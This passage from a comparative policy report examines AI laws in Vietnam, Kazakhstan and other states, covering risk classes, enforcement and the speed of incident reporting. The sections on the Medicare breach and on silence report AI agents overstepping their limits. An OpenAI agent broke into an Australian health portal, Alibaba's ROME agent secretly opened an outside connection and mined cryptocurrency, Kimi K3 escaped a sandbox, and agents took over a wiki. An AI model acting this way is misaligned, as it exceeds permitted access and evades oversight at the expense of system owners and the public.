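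The law also gives companies substantial help. Start-ups and small firms can get vouchers for computing power, free paperwork templates and help with the cost of conformity assessments. The state will set up an AI development fund, give AI products priority in public purchasing and invest in models for Vietnamese and minority languages. Companies in supervised trials may also receive exemptions from some duties. This fits the expectation that governments of this kind will actively promote AI.

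### Kazakhstan's bans and its AI ministry

Kazakhstan's law bans AI systems that can do any of seven things:

- manipulate people in ways that distort their decisions
- exploit weaknesses such as age or disability to cause harm
- score people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, unless another law allows it
- collect or process personal data illegally
- use biometric data to infer race, politics or religion in order to discriminate
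- detect emotions without consent, unless another law allows it
- create or distribute content that other laws prohibit

Five of these resemble bans in the EU's AI Act. The ban on emotion detection covers more places than the European one, which applies only to workplaces and schools. The last ban is open-ended, because any new restriction on speech automatically applies to AI as well. Vietnam similarly prohibits fake content that could seriously harm public order. *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) quotes Vietnamese lawyers who think the broad wording is intentional and leaves officials free to interpret it. These provisions fit the expectation of strict rules on speech, although both laws also ban manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

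Kazakhstan also has three classes of risk but defines them differently. A system is high-risk if its "disruption or termination" could cause an emergency or serious harm to the country or to people's lives. This definition suits a system that runs a power grid better than one used for recruitment. Recruitment software that unfairly rejects older applicants might cause no emergency if it stopped working, so its owner could classify it as medium-risk.

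High-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure must meet the same information security standards as state systems. Ministries can publish lists of trusted high-risk systems for their industries. To get a system listed, its owner must have it audited for illegal training data and banned functions, among other things.

Kazakhstan's government runs a national AI platform where companies and agencies can train and test models. Government bodies must supply it with data, except for "special state bodies", which include the security services. The platform could help small Kazakh companies that cannot afford their own chips. It also gives the government influence over which projects go ahead, because officials decide who gets priority for computing power.

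President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development by decree in September 2025, according to *AI Regulation And The Ministry Of Artificial Intelligence In Kazakhstan* (Amangeldy, 2026). The ministry makes policy, writes the detailed rules and supervises compliance. In January it began training about 100 senior officials to introduce AI in their departments, according to *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* (The Astana Times, 2026).

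### How the two bills changed

Vietnam's government drafted its law in about three months. It consulted AI companies, industry groups, research institutes and international experts, but the Business Software Alliance, which represents OpenAI and Microsoft among others, complained to Le that the deadlines were too short for detailed comments. An earlier draft had four classes of risk, like the EU's Act. The final text has three and lists forbidden uses separately. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025 with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to Asia News Network's *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025).

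Kazakhstan's bill spent longer in parliament and changed more. The lower house, the Mazhilis, received it in February 2025 and gave it a first reading in May. An early draft banned fully autonomous systems, defined as systems their owners could not control. It also banned real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, unless another law allowed it. Мой ГОРОД's *В Казахстане начнут штрафовать за дипфейки*, a Kazakh news report on the first reading, describes both bans.

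Neither is in the final law. It instead recognises a class of highly autonomous systems, whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, and leaves their regulation to other laws. A total ban might have covered an emergency brake that acts before a driver can intervene, so there were practical reasons for the change. But it also removed the part of the bill that dealt most directly with loss of control.

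The decision to drop the limit on live facial recognition fits other Kazakh policy. In a separate policing bill, the Senate kept a ban on wearing clothing in public that prevents facial recognition, with exceptions for health, weather and work, according to Orda.kz's *Senate Approves Facial Recognition Clause, Sends Bill Back to Majilis*.

The Senate did make the AI bill stricter in other ways, returning it in October with 13 amendments. Kupbayeva, in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*, reports that these would require owners to prevent harm as well as limit it, and would make some liability insurance mandatory. The Mazhilis accepted the changes, but the final law leaves the details of insurance to other legislation. Kazakhstan has since replaced both chambers with a single-chamber parliament, the Kurultai, so a second chamber can no longer send a bill back.

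It is less clear who influenced the Kazakh text. Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a Mazhilis deputy, was its main public advocate. A UNESCO assessment of the country's readiness for AI involves academics, companies and civil society, but it began only around the time the law took effect.

### What they borrowed from the EU and what they left out

The three laws use similar language about risk and human oversight, but they differ more on supervision, remedies and the police:

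| Provision | EU AI Act | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | National authorities must act independently and impartially | A ministry that also promotes AI | A ministry that also promotes AI |
| Remedies for individuals | A right to complain, and to an explanation of some important decisions | Compensation for harm from high-risk systems, and a general complaints procedure | A right to an explanation, partly on terms set by the user agreement |
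| Police and security services | Covers police, but exempts military, defence and national security uses | Exempts AI used solely for defence, security or ciphers | Has no general exemption, but lets other laws permit some banned uses |

Vietnam requires the organisations that assess high-risk systems to be independent, but not the ministry that oversees them. Both countries' ministries could still regulate private companies well. They are in a weaker position when another ministry's system is at fault, because the prime minister or president may want to protect it.

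Vietnam goes further on compensation than the EU's AI Act, which leaves the subject to other European laws. Vietnam also requires public agencies to assess the impact of their high-risk systems and publish the results, except for state secrets, business secrets and personal data. But if an AI system stops someone's benefits, the AI law gives that person no clear right to learn why. The agency only has to explain to the public in general terms how the system works.

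Kazakhstan's law gives a right to explanations to "users", defined as people who use an AI system for a task. A job applicant whom a company rejects with the help of AI may not qualify. Under another article, however, users can be the subjects of automated decisions, so a court could read the right more broadly. The company that owns the system also writes the user agreement, which partly determines what it must explain.

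The EU's AI Act also exempts national security, but it regulates the use of AI in ordinary police work and restricts live facial recognition. In Vietnam, the same ministry runs the police and domestic intelligence, so officials could try to describe much police work as national security. Kazakhstan's AI law does little to limit police use either. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford describes the country's use of AI in law enforcement as highly developed, and finds that legal limits in criminal cases would probably come indirectly from data protection law and the constitution.

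### Enforcement in 2026

Kazakhstan's fines have applied since January. Zakon.kz's *Новые штрафы за незаконное использование искусственного интеллекта появятся в Казахстане*, a legal news report, describes two offences. One is failing to tell users about AI-generated content that could mislead them. The other is failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system when this leads to harm, discrimination or the spread of false or banned information. Both apply only to the owners and holders of AI systems.

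A large company pays 432,500 tenge, about $940, for a first offence and twice that for another within a year, according to Profit.kz's *Казахстанцев начнут штрафовать за отсутствие маркировки ИИ-контента*. The fine would hardly matter to a bank, but officials can also suspend or ban a large company's system after a repeat offence, which is a more serious threat. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) add in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that bad publicity could cost a company more than the fine.

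Both countries have spent 2026 mostly writing rules. Vietnam approved an implementation plan in March, followed by the decree and the list of high-risk systems. Its main deadlines are still ahead. Kazakhstan has adopted seven national AI standards and is now considering rules for particular sectors. By late November, neither government had announced a prominent case against a major foreign developer under its new law. It is too early to tell how firmly officials will enforce the laws, or against whom.

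### Classifying a hospital triage model

A triage model uses symptoms and vital signs to rank patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency. If it ranks a woman with unusual heart attack symptoms too low, she may wait for hours. The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as high-risk.

Vietnam's general definition of high-risk AI seems to cover the triage model, since a mistake could kill someone. But the healthcare entries on the prime minister's list, as Mondaq summarises them, are AI-assisted surgical systems and autonomous surgical robots, so the model would not count as high-risk. It might be medium-risk if it chats with patients who could mistake it for a nurse, and low-risk if it only shows rankings to staff. The patient could not use the special compensation rule and would probably have to prove that somebody was at fault.

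The Ministry of Health can still set stricter conditions, because the law calls for extra care in medicine. The simplest improvement would be to add emergency triage to the list.

In Kazakhstan, the classification depends on what happens when the model fails. If nurses can return to their usual method within minutes, the hospital could reasonably call the model medium-risk. If one system ranked emergency patients for a whole region and nobody could replace it quickly, it would probably be high-risk. This test works for a power cut, but less well for a model that keeps running and ranks patients badly without anyone noticing. "Disruption" might include that kind of fault, but the owner classifies the system and has a reason to read the word narrowly.

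The hospital would also have to classify the model's autonomy. Autonomy is low if a nurse always makes the final choice, and medium if the model assigns places in the queue but staff can change them.

Kazakhstan may soon add rules for medical AI. A health bill passed its first reading on 25 November 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation*. It would set safety requirements for AI and keep doctors responsible for diagnosis and treatment. More than 700 health facilities already use AI, and one Kazakh system has analysed brain scans from over 23,500 patients with suspected strokes.

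### If a foreign model proved dangerous

The hardest case for both countries would be a popular foreign chatbot that turned out to be useful for attacking power grids. Because neither country has a well-known public laboratory that tests frontier models, officials would probably learn of the danger from the developer or a foreign safety institute. Vietnam's law requires companies to report serious incidents but generally does not require providers to hand over their models' parameters.

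Vietnam could then order a suspension or recall. The order would be easiest to enforce against a Vietnamese company that had built the model into its own product, because the foreign developer might have nobody in the country to receive the order. The law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact in Vietnam, and those whose systems need outside certification to have an office or representative there. But general-purpose chatbots are not among the listed systems as Mondaq describes them, so their developers may need neither.

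Kazakhstan has fewer legal tools. Its law does not define a developer, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov find it unclear how responsibility is divided between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local firm that installs its model and the Kazakh owner of the finished system. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that the bill would require platforms to label and verify apps and block dangerous ones. Its purpose is to protect children, but it could give officials a more practical tool.

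Both governments could also have internet providers block the service, as they have done with websites. This would stop most casual users but not a determined attacker with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. It also would not stop people running private copies of an open-weight model.

The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, among other duties. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Vietnam and Kazakhstan could have copied these rules, but a developer might have ignored them or withdrawn. Vietnam has about 100 million people and Kazakhstan about 20 million, compared with roughly 450 million in the EU, so a developer would lose much less by leaving either country.

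A ban would also hurt the country that imposed it. If hundreds of clinics used software built on the dangerous model, the health ministry would have to choose between leaving it running and sending staff back to paper. Vietnam's law partly addresses this by requiring important applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure, once the prime minister has listed them. Officials could switch off a model there without asking its developer, but they would still need a replacement, perhaps a foreign open-weight model, and foreign chips to run it.

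Requiring hospitals and power companies to test a backup model before they need one would make it easier for a minister to order a shutdown. But it would not protect Vietnam's or Kazakhstan's power grid from someone using the dangerous model in another country.

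## The same safety functions in these states and in liberal democracies

Liberal democracies do not always have stricter AI rules than the five states. The European Union has binding rules for the most powerful models, and China has them for public chatbots. Britain and the American federal government mostly rely on companies to cooperate, much as Singapore does. Democracies have a clearer advantage after something goes wrong, because courts, legislators and journalists can make a company or a ministry explain itself.

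### Seven functions, eight governments

The table shows the position in early December 2026. For courts and criticism, "binding" means the law and independent courts protect people who challenge the government, and "voluntary" means officials tolerate some criticism but critics cannot rely on the law. The other rows count only rules and practices specific to AI. In those rows, "binding" means a law creates a duty or an official power, and "voluntary" means the function depends on someone's cooperation. "Partly" means binding law covers only part of the country, or leaves out frontier models or the main dangers they pose. "Absent" means there is no well-known rule or practice.

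| Function | China | Singapore | UAE | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before release | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Partly |
| Technical testing | Partly | Voluntary | Voluntary | Partly | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Voluntary | Absent | Binding | Absent | Voluntary | Binding | Partly |
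| Outside audit | Partly | Voluntary | Voluntary | Partly | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary |
| Courts and legislatures | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Public criticism | Voluntary | Partly | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Power to stop a system | Binding | Absent | Absent | Binding | Partly | Absent | Binding | Absent |

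China's testing and incident duties are listed as partial because they mostly concern forbidden content. The Emirati rulers could certainly have a system switched off, but no AI law specifies who may order it or on what grounds. People in all five countries can sue companies, and sometimes public agencies. Only Singapore's courts have a strong reputation for independence, but the country's law on online falsehoods limits what they can review.

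Britain's column matches Singapore's in every row except courts and criticism.

### What Europe and California require

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict or recall models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, and there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

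California's law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. China's filing procedure does not cover internal use. But the maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, and the law does not let the state recall a model. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

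The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest group if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fall between these thresholds, so a Chinese developer offering such a model in both places would face the EU's strictest duties but not those in California's law.

Binding American rules on frontier AI safety are mainly state laws, and the Trump administration has tried to override them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado faced lawsuits from the department and Elon Musk's xAI, and in May it replaced its 2024 AI law with one that a privacy group says drops many safety and testing requirements.

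Congress may pass a federal AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model, even one that a company uses only internally, if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is expanding it. But Trump is still president, so a stricter version may not become law.

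### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, is one of the strongest public laboratories for testing frontier models. Developers often give it access to models before release, but they decide how much. The institute cannot delay or withdraw a model, and Britain has no frontier AI law that would let another authority do so on its advice.

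The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on agreements with developers. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release, so that officials can test the models' hacking abilities in secret.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee that receives the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

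A company faces no legal penalty for failing its audit under the accord. China's filing test is binding but mostly about speech, whereas the accord covers hacking, biological threats and models that break into other systems, which are closer to the main dangers of frontier AI.

### Labour rules

Employment law in democracies, as in China, mostly regulates how employers dismiss people and does not stop them from automating. If a private factory wants to replace 45 of its 400 workers with cameras, Chinese law requires the owner to explain the situation to the union or the staff 30 days ahead. British law requires at least 30 days of consultation, and EU law also requires consultation with workers' representatives. American federal law requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 people at a site, so these workers would have no federal right to notice.

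Some rules on AI at work go further in democracies. The EU bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its law on platform work, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a driver or courier. Since January, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers when they use AI in hiring or dismissal decisions. A broader EU duty to inform workers about high-risk AI does not yet apply.

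Independent worker organisations may matter more than any of these rules. In Germany, an employer needs the elected works council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff, whereas Chinese workers have no independent body that can withhold consent.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare portal, where it could run commands on the server without a password, and retrieved public and non-public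 data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The public learned of the breach 97 days later:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI found the breach in a review of past training runs and had recorded it by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI investigated but did not tell Australia |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | Officials confirmed the flaw and told ministers, and the prime minister then told the public |

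OpenAI sent its warning to an email address for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it the next afternoon and took four more days to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Its 12 members came from the governing Labor Party, the opposition Liberals and the independents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and written to technical contacts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia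 might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry, led by a Greens senator, had also called him and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

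The public pressure seems to have had some effect. OpenAI told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a duty to report. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government also plans a regulator that can impose large penalties, under a law due in parliament next year.

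So far these are only plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials "consider" mandatory reporting and sets no start date. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and that the police have opened no investigation because nobody formally reported a crime.

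Australian officials were also cautious about publicity. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The emails became public on 23 November only because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for them. Australia's institutions forced the company and the government to explain their delays, although they did not detect or prevent the breach.

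### What silence can show

None of the five states has a well-known case in which an AI agent broke into a government system and a legislature then questioned the developer in public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Some of those organisations may be in these countries, but their governments have not drawn attention to any notice.

Some information gets out. Around the end of 2025, developers linked to Alibaba published a technical paper about an agent called ROME. During training, it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The paper shows that Chinese engineers can publish an embarrassing failure, at least one that stayed mostly inside the company and did not involve the state. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got out of a testing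 sandbox in August, but that sandbox belonged to a British institute.

How much silence reveals depends on how likely an incident would have been to become public. Suppose that, before hearing any news, someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country had a serious incident this year. If 60 per cent of incidents there become public, then hearing nothing should lower the estimate:

chance of an incident, given silence = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent

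If 10 per cent become public, the same lack of reports lowers it only to about 47 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a year without public reports in the UAE is much weaker evidence of safety than such a year in Australia.

Silence is also not evidence of a cover-up. Singapore, the UAE, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have no developers training frontier agents, so they should have fewer incidents of this kind to hide. An agency may not know it was breached. Services Australia did not know that anyone had entered its portal until the attacker's developer wrote to it, and a Vietnamese or Kazakh agency might have missed a similar breach.

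### Whether concentrated power can stop AI sooner

A government without strong courts or an opposition can order a company to stop without a long dispute. This is one of the best arguments for concentrated power in an emergency, since a dangerous system might do great harm in a few days. But deciding to stop is only one of the steps:

time to stop = time to notice + time to tell someone with authority + time to decide + time to act

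In the Medicare case, officials took the portal offline 88 days after the breach. Nobody in the Australian government knew about the breach for the first 83 days. The agency closed the portal the same day technicians confirmed the flaw. A more powerful government could have saved a few days at most, unless it had also found out earlier.

China's crackdown on technology companies shows how fast its government can act. On 3 November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. In July the CAC had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores, days after it listed in New York. Later that month the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects.

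Some of the dangers were real. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only around 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. But officials had let this business grow for years, and the order came ten days after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. It is therefore hard to separate officials' concern about risk from their anger at his criticism.

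The government then changed course. Technology shares had lost more than $1 trillion in value, tutoring companies had laid off many young graduates, and Covid lockdowns were hurting the economy. In April 2022 the Party's leaders promised to support internet companies. In January 2023 Didi was allowed to register new users again, and officials said they had nearly finished correcting the financial businesses of 14 large platforms.

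Angela Huyue Zhang explains such swings in her 2024 book *High Wire*. When leaders want growth, agencies hesitate to restrain successful companies, and problems build up. Once the leaders signal alarm, agencies compete to show their obedience, and few officials will risk saying that the campaign has gone too far. The campaign continues until the economic damage worries the leaders enough to reverse it. The system can therefore go from too lenient to too harsh within a few years.

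Her account fits the crackdown well. In her writing on AI, she warns that lenient rules give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but could let risks grow until they cause serious accidents. The targets for spreading AI through the economy give officials a similar reason to hold back now. But AI regulation has been steadier so far. The CAC softened its chatbot rules after publishing a draft, and the commerce ministry consulted companies months before proposing export controls.

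Democracies can sometimes stop AI quickly too. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data for ChatGPT, and OpenAI suspended the service there within days. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with changes to its privacy controls. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Both governments used laws written for other purposes, and those laws might not cover a model that was dangerous in a different way.

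China probably has an advantage over liberal democracies in stopping a domestic AI service once its top leaders want it stopped. The advantage is smaller when the model is open-weight or foreign, or when the leaders have not yet heard about the danger.

### How slowly bad news travels

Authoritarian governments have a well-documented tendency to report good results. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and officials cannot easily fake it. For the same increase in light, the more authoritarian a government was, the more growth it reported. Martínez estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstated their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a government whose economy had grown by 2 per cent would report about 2.7 per cent.

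The study measures what governments tell the world, which may differ from what leaders hear in private. But Chinese leaders have also distrusted local statistics. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the head of a province and later prime minister, reportedly told the American ambassador that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the official growth figures were unreliable. An official whose superiors judge him by how fast he introduces AI has a similar reason to omit its failures from his reports.

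Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has a position on the Party commission above the CAC, so Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the CAC's AI threat assessments will reach the top quickly. It is harder to get a hospital, a company or a local government to report a fault in the first place.

People in democracies hide bad news as well. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In Washington, officials reportedly told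 CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations.

Democratic governments can also ignore public warnings for years. Starting in 2016, the Australian agency now called Services Australia used an automated calculation to send welfare recipients unlawful debt notices under a scheme known as Robodebt. Journalists, legislators and tribunals criticised the scheme, but the government kept defending it until a court challenge in late 2019. A royal commission published the internal record in 2023.

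Employees talked to Reuters about the wiki, and welfare recipients took their case to a judge. Both routes were slow, but they worked even though people in charge opposed them. In the five states, someone with the same information would have far fewer places to take it, so the main difference may be whether bad news gets out at all after the first person in charge tries to stop it.

### Experts without authority

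The Asia Society analysis finds a similar "expertise-authority gap" in Washington and Beijing. The people who best understand how to test frontier models often have no authority over them, while the officials with authority lack the skills to judge the models.

In Washington, CAISI has the most experience in testing frontier models but issues no licences and cannot delay a release. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more influence, but their work centres on intelligence and network defence. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, though only for a narrow set of dangers. No agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

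Political decisions have widened the gap. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the vice president and the treasury secretary will also join. The force gives AI policy more authority, but its leading members are not specialists in testing models.

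China's CAC can keep a chatbot off the market but specialises in online content and data. The industry ministry deals with standards and industrial policy, the planning commission with investment, and the police with cybercrime. The research institutes that can test models do not set national security priorities. China's closest counterpart to an AI safety institute is a network that does no testing itself, although several of its members do. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China at international meetings but cannot direct the agencies that would carry out an agreement.

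If a Shanghai laboratory found that a new Chinese model could hack into power stations, the laboratory would have to persuade the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry or the police to act, and each might see the problem as partly another agency's job. An American laboratory with the same finding would face similar confusion about which agency was responsible, although it could also go to Congress or a newspaper.

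The Chinese Communist Party has no rivals, but authority over AI is divided among agencies with different aims. Asia Society suggests that Xi has balanced senior leaders against one another instead of giving one of them the whole AI portfolio. This may protect his position but make it harder for anyone below him to act on a technical warning.

The gap is smaller where one body can both test and decide. The European Commission comes closest on paper, because its AI Office can evaluate models and the Commission can restrict them, though it still has to hire enough experts. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun has authority over almost everything to do with AI, but no independent expert has a secure position from which to disagree with him.

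### Regime type and its rivals

Regime type does not explain most of the differences in written rules. South Korea, a democracy, and Kazakhstan have both had general AI laws since January 2026, while Britain and the UAE have none. OhmyNews reports that South Korea's law covers ten areas of use, including health care, hiring and loans, and that the government has received only ten or so requests to confirm whether a system falls under it.

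Market size better explains which governments can make demands of foreign developers, since few companies would give up the EU's market to avoid a safety test. But the United States has a huge market and weak federal rules, so market size gives a government bargaining power without determining how it will use that power.

How close a country's developers are to the frontier helps to explain the American case. Many officials in Washington and Beijing fear that strict rules would help the other country's developers. The EU has fewer leading companies to protect, so it can regulate more easily. However, Singapore and the UAE have chosen light rules even though they lack frontier developers.

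State capacity matters most for testing. Britain, the United States, China and Singapore all have laboratories that can evaluate advanced models, though their political systems differ widely. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have stricter written rules than Singapore but no well-known laboratory of this kind.

Capacity cannot explain everything either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the US Food and Drug Administration's system for medical AI as strong on accountability. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. The American government can therefore regulate AI well where Congress has given an agency power, which suggests that the weak federal rules for frontier models are a political choice.

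Rost's study, one of the few structured comparisons of AI governance, covers six arrangements: American sentencing software, rules for medical devices, the EU's AI Act, Britain's AI institute, companies' voluntary commitments and, as an analogy, international nuclear inspection. Rost rated each on six criteria, from "strong" to "failing". Public justification of decisions and people's ability to contest them came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. American defendants, for example, cannot inspect sentencing software that may influence how long they spend in prison.

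The study has only one rater and leaves out China, because Rost does not read Chinese well enough to assess its rules. The arrangements for the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutions, so the study cannot separate the effect of the technology from the effect of poor design. It cannot test the effect of regime type at all. Similarly, the table of eight governments has too few cases to separate four explanations that often overlap.

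Regime type explains the rows on courts and criticism much better. This is partly true by definition, since independent courts and a free press are part of what makes a country a liberal democracy, but the difference has practical consequences. Britain and Singapore both have capable officials, good laboratories and voluntary AI rules, but only a Singaporean editor with leaked documents about a faulty government system would have to worry that a minister might order a correction.
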